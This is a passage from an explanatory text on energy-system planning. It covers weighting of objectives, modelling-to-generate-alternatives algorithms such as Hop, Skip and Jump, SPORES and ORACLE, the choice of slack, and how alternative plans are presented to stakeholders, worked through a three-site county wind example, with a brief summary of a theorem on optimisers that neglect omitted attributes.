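where each v is the plan's score on one objective, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the weights w add up to 1.

For the county, we set the cost score to run from 1 at 1,020 units to 0 at 1,080, and the land score from 1 at 197 hectares to 0 at 206. The table compares three of the plans at two slightly different sets of weights.

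| Plan (MW) | Cost score | Land score | Total, cost 70%, land 30% | Total, cost 65%, land 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 60, B 40 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.767 | 0.728 |
| A 60, C 40 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| B 60, C 40 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.183 | 0.186 |

Moving five percentage points of weight from cost to land reverses the order of the top two options. Few board members could say whether they would give cost a weight of 65 or 70 per cent.

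The ranking also depends on where the scales begin and end. Suppose the analyst drops the plan that costs 1,080 units, which was already outside the slack. The cost scale now ends at 1,070, the cost score of A 60, C 40 falls to 0.60, and A 60, B 40 ranks first again, even with the weights at 65 and 35. The analyst should therefore ask whether saving 60 units matters more than saving 9 hectares, and by how much, instead of asking how important cost is.

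The plan B 60, C 40 is dominated on cost and land, so no positive weights on those two objectives rank it first, and careful weighting can't make up for a missing objective.

### Eleven stakeholders and 691 plans

Bergup and colleagues combined multi-criteria analysis with modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), so that stakeholders' objectives shape the search for plans as well as the final scoring. They tested this on Ruhr University Bochum, a large German campus that needs a carbon-free energy supply by 2045.

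The researchers first interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and utility providers, using a master list as a prompt. The interviews produced 11 measurable objectives. For most of these, the researchers grouped the technologies that raise the measure most and those that raise it least. Only the pellet boiler and the biowaste plant, for instance, add truck deliveries to the campus. The program then maximised and minimised the use of each group while letting the cost exceed the minimum by no more than a set limit, which ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. This gave plans with many truck deliveries and plans with few, and likewise for the other objectives. Including the cheapest plan, there were 691 plans in all.

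In a second round, 12 of the 16 gave their weights. Two of them answered jointly, which left 11 sets of preferences. Most stakeholders rejected the weighted sum, because it lets a very good score on one objective make up fully for a very bad score on another. The researchers therefore used the formula

V = (Σ w v^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.2.

With γ = 1, the formula would be the ordinary weighted sum. If two objectives have equal weights, a plan that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other gets 0.5 from the weighted sum and 0.03 from the formula with γ = 0.2. A plan that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5 either way.

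The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder. No plan was in everybody's best 10 per cent, and averaging the rankings wouldn't have settled the matter fairly because, as Quade points out, Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few reasonable assumptions, no general procedure turns individual rankings into a group ranking. But every plan in anyone's best 10 per cent used the deep geothermal plant and the data centre's waste heat at full capacity. The stakeholders could therefore agree on those parts of the system even though they preferred different plans.

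The interviews' effect on the search is less clear. Compared with conventional MGA, which varied one technology at a time, the new grouping spread the plans more widely within each objective's range. It noticeably extended the range for only four objectives, including investment cost and the space needed on campus. All four depend on how much capacity the university installs, but the conventional search varied only how much energy each technology generated. The new method also contributed 560 plans, against 130 for the old one. Some of the gain may come from these differences rather than from the interviews.

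In the interviews, several stakeholders also named reliability as an important objective, but the energy model didn't represent it, so neither the search nor the scores accounted for it. Under the four tests, judging reliability is left to the people choosing until someone builds a model that can predict it.

### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain assumptions, an omitted factor comes out as badly as possible rather than about average.

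The model describes the state of the world by L attributes, such as profit or community well-being, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a program an objective that includes only J of the L attributes, and the program increases that objective as far as the constraint allows.

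They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it a little would free resources that the program could use to increase an attribute that counts towards the objective. The objective would then rise, so the state wouldn't be final.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the minimum is. The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. For any utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u must be compact, which loosely means that going far enough in any direction either breaks the constraint or takes utility below u. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, the person's utility ends up below u, however low u is and whichever J attributes the objective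 includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The program's objective is the sum of revenue and engagement only. Suppose that these two start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and nothing can go below zero, so utility starts at 16. As the program shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and diversity and well-being reach zero. The program's objective rises the whole time, from 2 to 14.1, so someone monitoring only the objective wouldn't see that utility had fallen.

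The example also shows how slack can increase utility. If the designers accept 5 per cent less than the maximum of the objective, revenue and engagement can be 6.7 each, which allows 2.2 each of diversity and well-being. Utility then rises from 14.1 to 17.9. Slack is a simple way to limit how hard a system optimises when its objective may be wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem's paper among several on such limits.

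This is a favourable case, though. A program could also leave diversity at zero despite the slack. The gain is large because the constraint uses squares, so achieving the last few per cent of the objective means giving up a lot of the other attributes. The county's trade-offs are linear, so giving up 5 per cent of the objective there would improve the other attributes much less.

The theorems also assume that all the attributes compete for the same resources, which often isn't true. For example, if the residents near C objected instead of those near A, the county's cheapest plan would happen to suit them. The analysis covers only one person with fixed preferences, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave groups to future work.

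Setting a minimum for the omitted attributes also changes the result. If diversity and well-being couldn't fall below 4, utility in the example would end at 19.7, well above its starting value. One of the paper's remedies goes further and has the program keep every omitted attribute at its current value. Boston could have done something similar by limiting how far any school's start time moved. But a program can keep an attribute fixed only if someone has identified it first.

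### Modelling the missing factor

A natural objection to leaving a consideration to people is that the analyst should add it to the model instead. People can inspect an explicit weight, and it applies equally to every plan. A board that rejects A 60, B 40 for the sake of the residents is giving up 50 units for their consent, whether or not it writes the number down, and next year it may give up a different amount for the consent of a poorer neighbourhood.

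The objection is right for any factor that passes the four tests, and a better model of reliability at Bochum may well be worth the money. But adding one factor doesn't account for the others still left out. The theorems hold for any objective that omits at least one attribute, so if the website's designers added diversity, well-being would still fall to its minimum. Some factors, usually including public acceptance, also fail the tests for reasons that more modelling can't fix.

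The Bochum study came closest to scoring feasibility with two ratings, one for regulatory burden and one for technical burden. Experts rated each technology from 1 to 7, and the ratings of a plan's technologies determined its score. A few ratings therefore covered all 691 plans and let the program search for plans with a low burden. The results also suggested that feasibility wasn't what divided the stakeholders, which is useful to know before a meeting. To account for uncertainty, the researchers treated every value between the lowest and highest expert estimates as equally likely.

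Still, a rating of 4 does not mean twice the burden of a 2. Opposition can also depend on where a plant goes and who proposes it, which a score based on technologies can't reflect. Neither rating measures whether the people on campus would accept the plan.

In the county's case, suppose an expert rates acceptance on the same scale and gives the plan B 60, C 40 a 6. The board weights acceptance at 50 per cent, cost at 35 and land at 15, and the analyst converts the ratings to scores between 0 and 1. B 60, C 40 then totals 0.51. The plan A 60, B 40 loses with 0.47 if the expert rates its acceptance 2, but wins with 0.55 if the rating is 3. Two sensible people could easily differ by that one point, so totals given to two decimal places look more precise than they are. The weighted sum also treats opposition at A as a deduction from the plan's score, but that opposition would actually leave the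 county with 40 MW instead of 100.

It is often better to work out how likely opposition would have to be to change the decision. B 60, C 40 costs 50 units more than the cheapest plan. If p is the probability that the residents block construction at A, and D is what a blocked site would cost the county, the extra 50 units are worth paying when p × D is more than 50. If D is 500 units, the threshold is 10 per cent. The board members then need to agree only on whether the probability is above 10 per cent, not on its exact value.

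D is also a guess. If it were only 100 units, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and the board might split. But the members would then be arguing about the residents, whom they know something about, instead of about a rating.

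## Generating different plans that are nearly as good

Before the county board can weigh 50 units of extra cost against the risk of a blocked site, someone must find the plan that costs 50 units more. A planner can do this by hand for three sites, but a national energy model typically has well over 100,000 variables. Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) provides the systematic search that its users need.

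### A budget and a new objective

Nearly all MGA methods start by finding the cheapest plan. They then turn cost from an objective into a constraint, a budget equal to the lowest cost plus the slack. The program is now free to optimise something else, and it solves

minimise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

subject to this budget and all the original constraints. Each x is a quantity that the analyst wants to vary, such as the megawatts at one site, and each w is a weight. A positive weight makes the program build less of something, and a negative weight makes it build more. Changing the weights and solving again can produce a different plan.

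*ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) observes that most MGA algorithms differ only in how they choose the weights. The choice matters because finding each new plan takes about as much computation as solving the original problem, which can take hours for a large model.

### Hop, Skip and Jump

The oldest of these algorithms is Hop, Skip and Jump, which Brill, Chang and Hopkins described in their 1982 land-use paper, *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*. It penalises whatever earlier plans have used:

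1. Find the cheapest plan and set the budget.
2. Give each variable a weight equal to the number of plans so far in which it is above zero.
3. Minimise the weighted sum within the budget, and add the result to the list of plans.
4. Go back to step 2, unless there are already enough plans or the search has stopped producing new ones.

The original version could handle several modelled objectives, and every alternative had to meet a target for each one. Brill, Chang and Hopkins tried it on a problem from a regional planning commission, and it produced plans that met the targets but assigned the land very differently.

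With 5 per cent slack, the county's budget is 1,071 units. The cheapest plan uses A and B, so both get a weight of 1 and the program minimises A + B. The lowest possible total is 40 MW, with site C full at 60 MW. Every split of the 40 MW between A and B gives the same total, so the planner breaks the tie by cost, which puts 40 MW at A and 60 MW at C.

Two plans have now used A, one has used B and one has used C, so the program minimises 2A + B + C. Because the three sites must total 100 MW, this sum equals 100 + A and is lowest when A is zero. The cheapest plan with nothing at A puts 60 MW at B and 40 MW at C, which is the plan the county needs.

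| Round | The program minimises | Plan (MW) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | cost | A 60, B 40 | 1,020 |
| 1 | A + B | A 40, C 60 | 1,060 |
| 2 | 2A + B + C | B 60, C 40 | 1,070 |
| 3 | 2A + 2B + 2C | every plan scores 200 | – |

In the third round, two plans have used each site, so the weights are all equal and the search stalls. The earlier success also depended partly on how the solver broke a tie. Suppose it had returned A 18, B 22, C 60 in the first round, which costs 1,071 and scores just as well on A + B. All three sites would then count as used, and the next objective would be 2A + 2B + C. Minimizing it would again put 60 MW at C, so the search could return the same plan forever.

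Hop, Skip and Jump also works for yes-or-no choices. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* applies it to switching power lines by minimising the number of previously connected lines that stay connected. According to the paper, even a slack of zero would probably leave many plans to find, because many switching patterns can support the same mix of generators.

### Differences in technology and in place

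Counting how many earlier plans used a site treats one megawatt there the same as 60. A variant instead adds up the share of each site's maximum that earlier plans used. The county's cheapest plan fills A and takes up two-thirds of B, so the weights start at 1 for A, 0.67 for B and 0 for C. The next plan puts 18 megawatts at A, 22 at B and 60 at C, and the one after that puts 58 at B and 42 at C. Both cost 1,071 units. The search again reaches a plan without A in two rounds, but it doesn't need a tie-break.

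The SPORES algorithm (short for spatially explicit practically optimal alternatives) began as a combination of these relative weights with a push on particular technologies. In outline, it solves

minimise a Σ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ± b Σ xₜⱼ.

The first sum runs over every technology i at every place j, and w grows as earlier plans use that technology there. The second sum is the total capacity of one technology t across all places. A plus sign pushes that total down and a minus sign pushes it up. The coefficients a and b determine how much each sum counts.

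Suppose the county could also install solar panels. A search that rewards only new locations might move the turbines from A to C, which would matter to the neighbours. If the search tried only to reduce wind power, it might replace the turbines at A with solar panels, which would matter more to the birdwatcher. *What is redundant and what is not?* (Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger, 2023) found a trade-off between varying locations and varying technologies, and recommended a hybrid search. SPORES can also set its weights from people's preferences once they have seen some plans.

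### Random directions and extremes

With Hop, Skip and Jump, a computer has to finish one plan before it can work out the weights for the next. The random-vector method instead draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, so many computers can search at the same time.

In the county, a random search gives 60 MW to the site with the lowest weight, 40 MW to the next and nothing to the site with the highest, as long as the budget allows. It returns B 60, C 40 when B has the lowest weight and A the highest. That is one of six equally likely orders, so ten draws have about an 84 per cent chance of finding the plan. Larger models have far more possible orders, but Turan and colleagues note that two random directions in a space with many variables are likely to be nearly at right angles, so the first draws explore quite different parts of it. With unlimited draws, the method finds every corner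 of the near-optimal region.

Another simple method minimises and then maximises each variable in turn. For the county this takes six runs, and the run that minimises A finds the plan B 60, C 40. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, applied the idea to groups of variables, such as the total capacity of one technology or one region. They point out that any total between a group's minimum and maximum is achievable, but not every combination that adds up to it.

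The same is true across groups. At 5 per cent slack, the county can put nothing at A or 60 MW at C, but it can't do both, because the other 40 MW would have to go to B and the plan would cost 1,080 units. A chart that gives only the range for each site would not show this.

### What every affordable plan has in common

Minimising a variable also shows how much of it every near-optimal plan must have. Dubois and Ernst define a necessary condition as a statement that is true of every near-optimal plan. To find one, the analyst picks a quantity, such as the megawatts at A, and minimises it within the budget, which takes one run of the model. If the minimum is c, every near-optimal plan has at least c. A higher threshold would not be a necessary condition, because the plan that reaches the minimum has only c.

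With 2 per cent slack, the county's budget is 1,040.4 units. A plan that uses as little of A as possible fills B, the next cheapest site, and splits the remaining 40 MW between A and C. Its cost is

630 + 10A + 11(40 − A) = 1,070 − A.

To stay within the budget, A must be at least 29.6 MW.

| Slack | Budget | Least possible at A (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,030.2 | 39.8 |
| 2% | 1,040.4 | 29.6 |
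| 3% | 1,050.6 | 19.4 |
| 4% | 1,060.8 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 1,071.0 | 0 |

These figures would help in a negotiation between the residents near A and a treasurer who won't go above 2 per cent. If the residents want no turbines at all, no plan satisfies both sides. The table also shows that each megawatt removed from A costs one unit. If the residents would tolerate 30 MW, the two sides can settle that amount and argue about the other 70. If they would block 30 MW as readily as 60, the treasurer learns that a limit of 2 per cent rules out every plan that could actually deliver 100 MW.

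Dubois and Ernst computed such conditions for the European electricity grid in 2050, with carbon emissions 99 per cent below their 1990 level. The cheapest plan has 249 gigawatts (GW) of new batteries, but none are necessary at 5 per cent slack. The necessary amount of new transmission capacity halves at 10 per cent slack. By contrast, Europe needs at least 600 GW of wind and solar power even at 20 per cent slack, compared with 862 GW in the cheapest plan. Either onshore wind or solar can fall to zero, but offshore wind can't.

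This does not mean that a plan can drop both onshore wind and solar. Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, warn that two technologies may be able to replace each other even when a plan cannot leave out both. Similarly, at 5 per cent slack the county can do without any one site, but not without two.

The conditions also depend on the data, as Dubois and Ernst acknowledge. If a megawatt at C cost 10.5 units instead of 11, the minimum at A with 2 per cent slack would fall from 29.6 MW to 19.2 MW. An analyst should try other plausible costs before telling negotiators that 29.6 MW is unavoidable.

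### Blending plans

Searches that optimise a weighted sum tend to return extreme plans, and a board may prefer a compromise. In many models the analyst can make one by averaging two of these plans. For example, averaging a plan with A 60 and B 40 and a plan with B 60 and C 40 gives A 30, B 50 and C 20. This plan costs 1,045 units, halfway between the costs of the other two.

The average is sure to be feasible because the county's model is linear. Each constraint limits a weighted sum of the variables, and if two plans both keep that sum within the limit, so does any average of them. The budget is another such constraint. Mathematicians call a set of plans convex if it contains every average of its members.

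Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives*, used this property to make plans almost instantly. They first generated 200 random-vector plans for a three-zone electricity model of New England with 10 per cent slack, each taking around ten minutes to compute. A laptop then made 50 new blends in 0.03 seconds. The program can also search for the best blend, and in one test it took 0.02 seconds to find the plan with the least gas capacity among those already mapped.

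They suggest how two groups might negotiate with such a tool. An environmental group could ask for the plan that converts the least prime farmland within the budget, and a climate group could add a limit on new gas plants. Each group could then see how its request affects the other's.

A blend's capacities are exact, but its cost and emissions are estimates. Averaging two plans also averages how they run their power stations, and the blended system could usually run more cheaply. When Lau and colleagues put their 50 blends through the full model, they found that the estimates had overstated total cost by about 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at the high end. Emissions estimates were usually within 10 per cent, with some outliers, and erred in both directions. Planners should therefore run their chosen blend through the full model before approving it.

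They also propose blending as a shortcut for trying a smaller slack. To go from 10 to 6 per cent, the analyst mixes 60 per cent of each alternative with 40 per cent of the cheapest plan. The results stay within the new budget but may not cover everything it allows. In the county example, going from 5 to 2 per cent turns B 60, C 40 into A 36, B 48, C 16, but the true minimum at A is 29.6 MW, not 36. Blending is a good way to get more plans, but it can't establish a necessary condition.

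### When a blend fails

Averaging two plans can produce an unusable one when each choice has only a few possible options. If a San Francisco school starts at 7:50 in one timetable and 8:40 in another, the average is 8:15, which isn't one of the district's three start times. Likewise, a patch of sea is either inside a marine reserve or outside it, so a plan that includes the patch can't be averaged with one that leaves it out.

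A blend of two affordable plans can exceed the budget even when it makes physical sense. Suppose each site the county uses needs an access road costing 40 units. The cheapest plan, A 60, B 40, then costs 1,100 units including its two roads, and 5 per cent slack gives a budget of 1,155. B 60, C 40 also needs two roads and costs 1,150. The plan halfway between them uses all three sites, so it needs three roads and costs 1,165, which is 10 units over budget.

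For such problems the analyst has to run the full model for every alternative. Viens and colleagues point to DiversiTree, an algorithm designed to find varied near-optimal plans when some variables must be whole numbers.

### Mapping the whole region

If blends are feasible, an algorithm can try to map every near-optimal plan at once. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that does this in two phases. The program first minimises and maximises each quantity. It then computes the smallest convex shape that contains all the plans found so far, and searches outwards at right angles to each face. If near-optimal plans lie beyond a face, the search finds one and the shape grows. The program can stop when the shape's volume barely changes from one round to the next.

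In the second phase, the method draws blends evenly from inside the shape. Pedersen and colleagues drew 500,000 for the European electricity system. Some plans that cost slightly more than the minimum did better on equality, land use or speed of construction. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) applies the same method to imported fuels, with a slack of 10 per cent.

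The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of quantities. Pedersen and colleagues couldn't handle more than ten on a machine with 64 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Their stopping rule is also unreliable, because the volume can stop growing when the search is poor, even if there is more to find.

Turan and colleagues' method, ORACLE, maintains an inner shape containing every blend of the known plans, all of them certainly near-optimal, and an outer shape containing everything the program hasn't ruled out. In each round, the program picks the point of the outer shape furthest from the inner one and solves the full model to find the near-optimal plan closest to that point. Adding this plan enlarges the inner shape. If the chosen point wasn't near-optimal, the program also removes a slice containing it from the outer shape. The search ends when the gap between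 the shapes is below a tolerance, such as 0.1 GW. The analyst then knows how far any near-optimal plan can be from the nearest plan in the inner shape.

Finding the furthest point was the bottleneck. In *G-ORACLE*, Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) tested the method on a European model with eight technologies, and by round 94 this step took more than eight hours. They proved that the furthest point can always be found at a corner of the outer shape, so the program needs to check only the corners. In their version, the step took at most seven seconds in each of 247 rounds. There can still be too many corners when there are many quantities, so a planner with hundreds of sites can't map them all this way.

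### How the searches compare

Lau, Patankar and Jenkins (2024), in *Measuring exploration*, compared four existing methods, partly on a three-zone electricity model covering every hour of a year. Using random vectors explored the near-optimal region most broadly, while minimising and maximising each variable produced the most extreme plans. These two methods were equally fast, and Lau and colleagues recommended combining them and running the computations in parallel.

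They also recommended varying what the system builds rather than how much each plant generates. If the new objective rewards low output from gas plants, the model may leave those plants idle even when running them would be cheaper. The plan then looks different only because it runs the system in an odd way.

Turan and colleagues updated the comparison in 2025 with a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050. They varied the capacities of six kinds of power plant and allowed each method up to 200 runs. They then measured the largest remaining gap between the inner and outer shapes.

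| Method | Largest gap between the shapes |
|---|---|
| Hop, Skip and Jump | almost unchanged |
| SPORES | fell quickly, then levelled off |
| Random vector, or min/max followed by random | from 40 GW to about 4.5 GW |
| ORACLE | below 1 GW after 30 runs, 0.1 GW after 144 |

The weak result for Hop, Skip and Jump agrees with earlier work. The gap is a less fair measure of the random searches, because it depends on what a method can prove as well as what it has found. The random searches produced an inner shape with almost the same volume as ORACLE's, so they had found most of the region but could not prove it. They still missed part of it by more than the tolerance.

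The Swiss model also treats the country as a single point, so it couldn't be used to test variety in location, which is what SPORES was designed for. The comparison left out Pedersen and colleagues' method for computational reasons, although its six quantities are within the limit of about eight that Turan and colleagues give for that method.

They also looked for plans that the other methods had missed. One had moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas, while the closest plan from the min/max search had a lot of wind and no solar. From the min/max results, an analyst might have concluded that the moderate mix wasn't viable. But blending extreme plans tends to produce moderate mixes, so a board with an interpolation tool might well have found it. Blending the plans from Hop, Skip and Jump would help much less, because they covered only a very small part of the near-optimal region.

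For a linear model, it therefore makes sense to minimise and maximise each quantity first, then add random directions and blend the results. SPORES is worth the extra effort if the dispute is about places. ORACLE or its faster version is worthwhile when someone wants to claim that no other kind of plan exists, which the random searches can't support.

### How much slack to allow

The slack usually lies between 2 and 20 per cent. Lombardi and colleagues, in their 2025 review, say that historical evidence supports this range only narrowly. They rely on a study by Evelina Trutnevyte (2016), who modelled the past development of Britain's electricity system and compared the results with what happened. Actual decisions departed substantially from the cheapest path. Lombardi and colleagues argue that this was mostly because decision-makers valued certain features more than the savings. Recent pilot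 studies with stakeholders point to a similar range.

Past spending is an imperfect guide to how much more than the minimum people will knowingly pay. Some of the gap between actual and least-cost spending probably comes from mistakes and from fuel prices that nobody predicted, not from a choice to allow slack. The evidence also comes from one country, and a county board may accept more or less slack than the British electricity industry.

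Even a small slack allows large differences. Across six studies that Lombardi and colleagues collected, a 2 per cent increase in cost allowed wind capacity to change by up to 47 per cent of the cheapest plan's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by up to 68 per cent. The slack should be at least as large as the uncertainty in the costs. If a megawatt at C turns out to cost 10.5 units instead of 11, the plan B 60, C 40 is 2.9 per cent above the minimum. A planner who had set the slack at 4 per cent would have excluded that plan because the cost at C was overestimated.

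The slack that a percentage allows also depends on what the model counts as cost. If the county adds 500 units for a grid upgrade that every plan needs, the minimum rises to 1,520 units, and 5 per cent of that is 76 units instead of 51. B 40, C 60, which was previously too expensive, now qualifies, although nothing about the sites has changed. A board would do better to express the slack as a sum of money and discuss who will pay it.

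The analyst can search with the widest slack anyone would consider and let people discard the expensive plans later, so there is no need to fix the number in advance. Lombardi and colleagues advise testing tighter and wider values and stating which one the study used. Reporting the slack at which a conclusion changes is even more informative. The county can do without site A once the slack reaches 4.9 per cent, and the board can decide whether that is too much.

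### Who decides what counts as different

Lau, Wang and colleagues argue that modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) frees researchers from having to assume what stakeholders want. But someone still has to choose which quantities the search varies, and *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists the subjectivity of this choice as one of the method's limitations.

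The objection is serious. Suppose the county's planner regards A and B as "the north" and C as "the south", and searches for plans that differ in how much they build in each. The north can have as little as 40 MW or as much as 100. Breaking ties by cost, as before, gives one plan with 40 MW at A and 60 at C, and another with 60 at A and 40 at B. These plans differ as much as possible by the planner's measure, but both build at A. The tie-break makes this worse because A is the cheapest site, so it is always chosen before B.

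Mapping the whole region doesn't fully solve the problem, because the analyst still has to pick a few quantities to map. The units also matter. Turan and colleagues measured differences in gigawatts, so a gigawatt of coal power counted the same as a gigawatt of solar, though the neighbours wouldn't see them as equal. Lau, Wang and colleagues also point out that how often a choice appears among the generated plans doesn't show how feasible or likely it is in practice, so it doesn't mean much if, say, four plans out of five build at A.

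The modeller has even more control when producing only one plan, though, and the choice of quantities is at least easy to see and change. At Bochum, Bergup and colleagues based the groups on what people had said in interviews. Lombardi and colleagues recommend a simpler check. Whenever researchers call a technology indispensable, someone should minimise its use within the budget and see whether it disappears from the plan. Any stakeholder could ask for this run. A commissioner who expects a lawsuit at site A but doesn't want to say so could ask the analyst to minimise the use of each of the three sites in turn.

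Minimising each site separately works for three sites. But Pedersen and colleagues mention a study that divided central Europe into 650 regions, where this would take 650 runs for a single technology. With a model that size, the analyst has to decide which regions to test, preferably after asking the people who live there.

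## Showing the plans so that people can choose

The search at Bochum left the analysts with 691 plans, more than anyone on a county board will read. Someone has to decide how many to show, which figures to print beside them and what appears first on the screen. Each of these decisions can change the final choice, even if every plan shown is feasible and affordable.

### How many plans

People can get to know four plans well enough to argue about them. Lombardi and colleagues report that energy planners have been slow to adopt MGA partly because stakeholders ask for simple results. But whoever picks the four plans has rejected all the others, for reasons the board may never hear. A common remedy is an interactive tool that lets people explore the whole set of plans with sliders.

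In *Are interactive web-tools for environmental scenario visualization worth the effort?*, Xexakis and Trutnevyte (2019) compared letting people build their own plans with showing them ready-made ones. They randomly assigned 313 Swiss adults, none of whom worked or studied in the energy sector, to one of two websites about the country's electricity supply in 2035. One had sliders for 13 options, such as solar cells, imports and savings, and showed seven impacts of the mix the user built. The other used screenshots from the same tool to show four ready-made mixes, with short descriptions. Participants could consult their website while they marked seven statements as true or false.

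| Average | Four scenarios | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 7 | 4.03 | 3.54 |
| Wrong answers | 1.57 | 2.10 |
| "Don't know" | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| Self-rated understanding (6–42) | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Time on the website | 339 seconds | 366 seconds |

Only the differences in correct and wrong answers were statistically significant. The people with sliders understood less but didn't feel that they did, and they trusted the information just as much.

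Xexakis and Trutnevyte suggest that building a mix to check each statement took more mental effort than looking at four pictures. The quiz probably favoured people who saw the short list, since a statement about "any scenario" is easier to check against four mixes than against everything that 13 sliders can produce. The experiment also changed the format and the number of plans together, so it doesn't show whether four plans are better than twelve. The earlier comparisons they review had mixed results. In one, people with an interactive tool were better at finding the appliance with the lowest lifetime cost than people who had seen slides.

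A sensible compromise is to show a few plans first and keep the full set available for anyone who wants to follow up an idea, though the designer still has to decide how to choose those few.

### Drawing up the shortlist

One method is to sort the plans into groups and show one plan from each. The usual algorithm, k-means clustering, starts with a chosen number of provisional centres. It assigns each plan to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its plans, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to group many near-optimal routes to net-zero emissions and find representative ones. One representative route relied more on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and another relied more on capturing it at its source.

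Whether the board sees a plan can depend on the number of groups. Five of the county's extreme plans are within 5 per cent of the minimum cost. With two groups, the tightest grouping puts A 60, B 40; A 40, B 60; and B 60, C 40 in the first group, and A 60, C 40 and A 40, C 60 in the second. The plan nearest the centre of the first group is A 40, B 60, and both plans in the second group also build at A, so the board sees no plan that avoids A. With three groups, B 60, C 40 has its own group, so the board sees it.

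An analyst should therefore try different numbers of groups and look at the plans furthest from each group's centre. Showing a real plan near the centre is also safer than showing the centre itself, which is an average and may not be feasible if the model has yes-or-no choices.

Carnegie Mellon's researchers warn that representative groups can be biased unless the search has explored the near-optimal plans thoroughly. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (2024) generated 80 alternatives for Portugal, 50 by varying the power sector and ten each by varying heating, mobility and synthetic fuels. A shortlist drawn from all 80 would reflect a much more thorough search of power-sector options than of heating options.

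Another method picks plans for their differences. The analyst starts with the cheapest plan and keeps adding the one furthest from all those already on the list. In the county, the first plan is (A 60, B 40), and the next two are (A 40, C 60) and (B 60, C 40), in either order. This method finds the plan without A, but it fills the list with extremes. A board that dislikes extremes may choose a plan in the middle, so the choice of extremes can influence which compromise looks reasonable.

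Users can also narrow the set of plans themselves. *User preference extraction using dynamic query sliders in conjunction with UPS-EMO algorithm* (2011) describes sliders that set an upper and a lower limit on each objective and hide the plans outside those limits. These limits are easy to understand because they apply directly to consequences like cost. But like the Pareto front, a filter on modelled consequences can exclude a plan that someone would prefer for reasons outside the model. If a board member asks for at most 200 hectares, the plan B 60, C 40 disappears because it needs 204, and she never learns that it was the only affordable plan without A. She would find it with a slider for the megawatts at A, so a tool should offer sliders for what each plan builds as well as for its consequences.

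### The figures beside each plan

Every figure on the screen draws attention to one consequence and away from the others. The Swiss tool shows seven impacts, which are climate, air pollution, water, landscape, accidents, cost and reliability. Its developers chose them with the help of earlier research, including interviews about what non-experts wanted to know. If the county shows only cost and land, board members have to remember the residents near site A for themselves. A line reading "uses site A: yes" would remind them without suggesting that anyone had measured the opposition.

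The scale of a chart also affects how different the plans look. On a bar that runs from zero to 1,080 units, the cheapest plan fills 94 per cent and the plan "B 60, C 40" fills 99 per cent, so they look almost the same. If the bar starts at 1,020 instead, the cheapest plan is empty and the other is 83 per cent full. Both charts are accurate. It helps to print the difference in money per household that will pay for it, and to say which households those are.

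Deciding whether to mark the cheapest plan is harder. People need to know the lowest possible cost to see how much a preference adds to it, and taxpayers have a fair claim to that information. But if a plan is labelled "optimal", anyone who prefers another has to argue against it, so the label should read "lowest cost". A designer can also let people make a first choice, then show them the cheapest plan and ask whether they want to change. This records how much the information changed their choices.

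Showing a separate cost range for each plan can mislead people about which is cheaper. Suppose a megawatt at C could cost from 10.5 to 11 units. The plan B 60, C 40 then costs 1,050 to 1,070 units, and B 40, C 60 costs 1,050 to 1,080. The first plan is never more expensive, because whatever raises its cost raises the second plan's cost more. But if the ranges are drawn as two overlapping bars, it looks as if either plan might turn out cheaper. It is more useful to show the difference between the plans under the same assumptions, which is zero to 10 units. Showing a range does stop people from reading too much into small differences, though a very wide one may lead them to ignore cost altogether.

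### Where the user starts

A tool with sliders must give each one a starting position. In *Effects of exemplar scenarios on public preferences for energy futures*, Demski, Spence and Pidgeon tested how much these positions matter, using my2050, a tool that the British government had launched the year before. Users build an energy system for 2050 by setting seven supply levers and seven demand levers at levels from 0 to 3. They can submit the result only if it cuts carbon emissions by 80 per cent from 1990.

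In August 2012, 1,800 people started with every lever at zero. Another 204 started from a finished plan with nuclear power, biofuels and carbon capture at 3 and wind power at zero. A third group of 210 started from a plan with offshore wind, other renewables and home efficiency at 3 and no nuclear power or carbon capture. Both of these groups had instructions to change the plan to fit their own vision.

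The final plans differed on almost every lever, and the differences were in the direction of the starting plans. People who began with a lot of nuclear power ended with more of it than the others did, but those who began with no renewables still added high levels of them. Demski and colleagues conclude that a starting plan influences people most on options they feel unsure or ambivalent about, such as carbon capture.

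Respondents differed widely on onshore wind, yet the starting plan made little difference to the average answer. People who disagree may each be sure of their own view, so a wide spread of answers isn't enough to show that opinions are weak.

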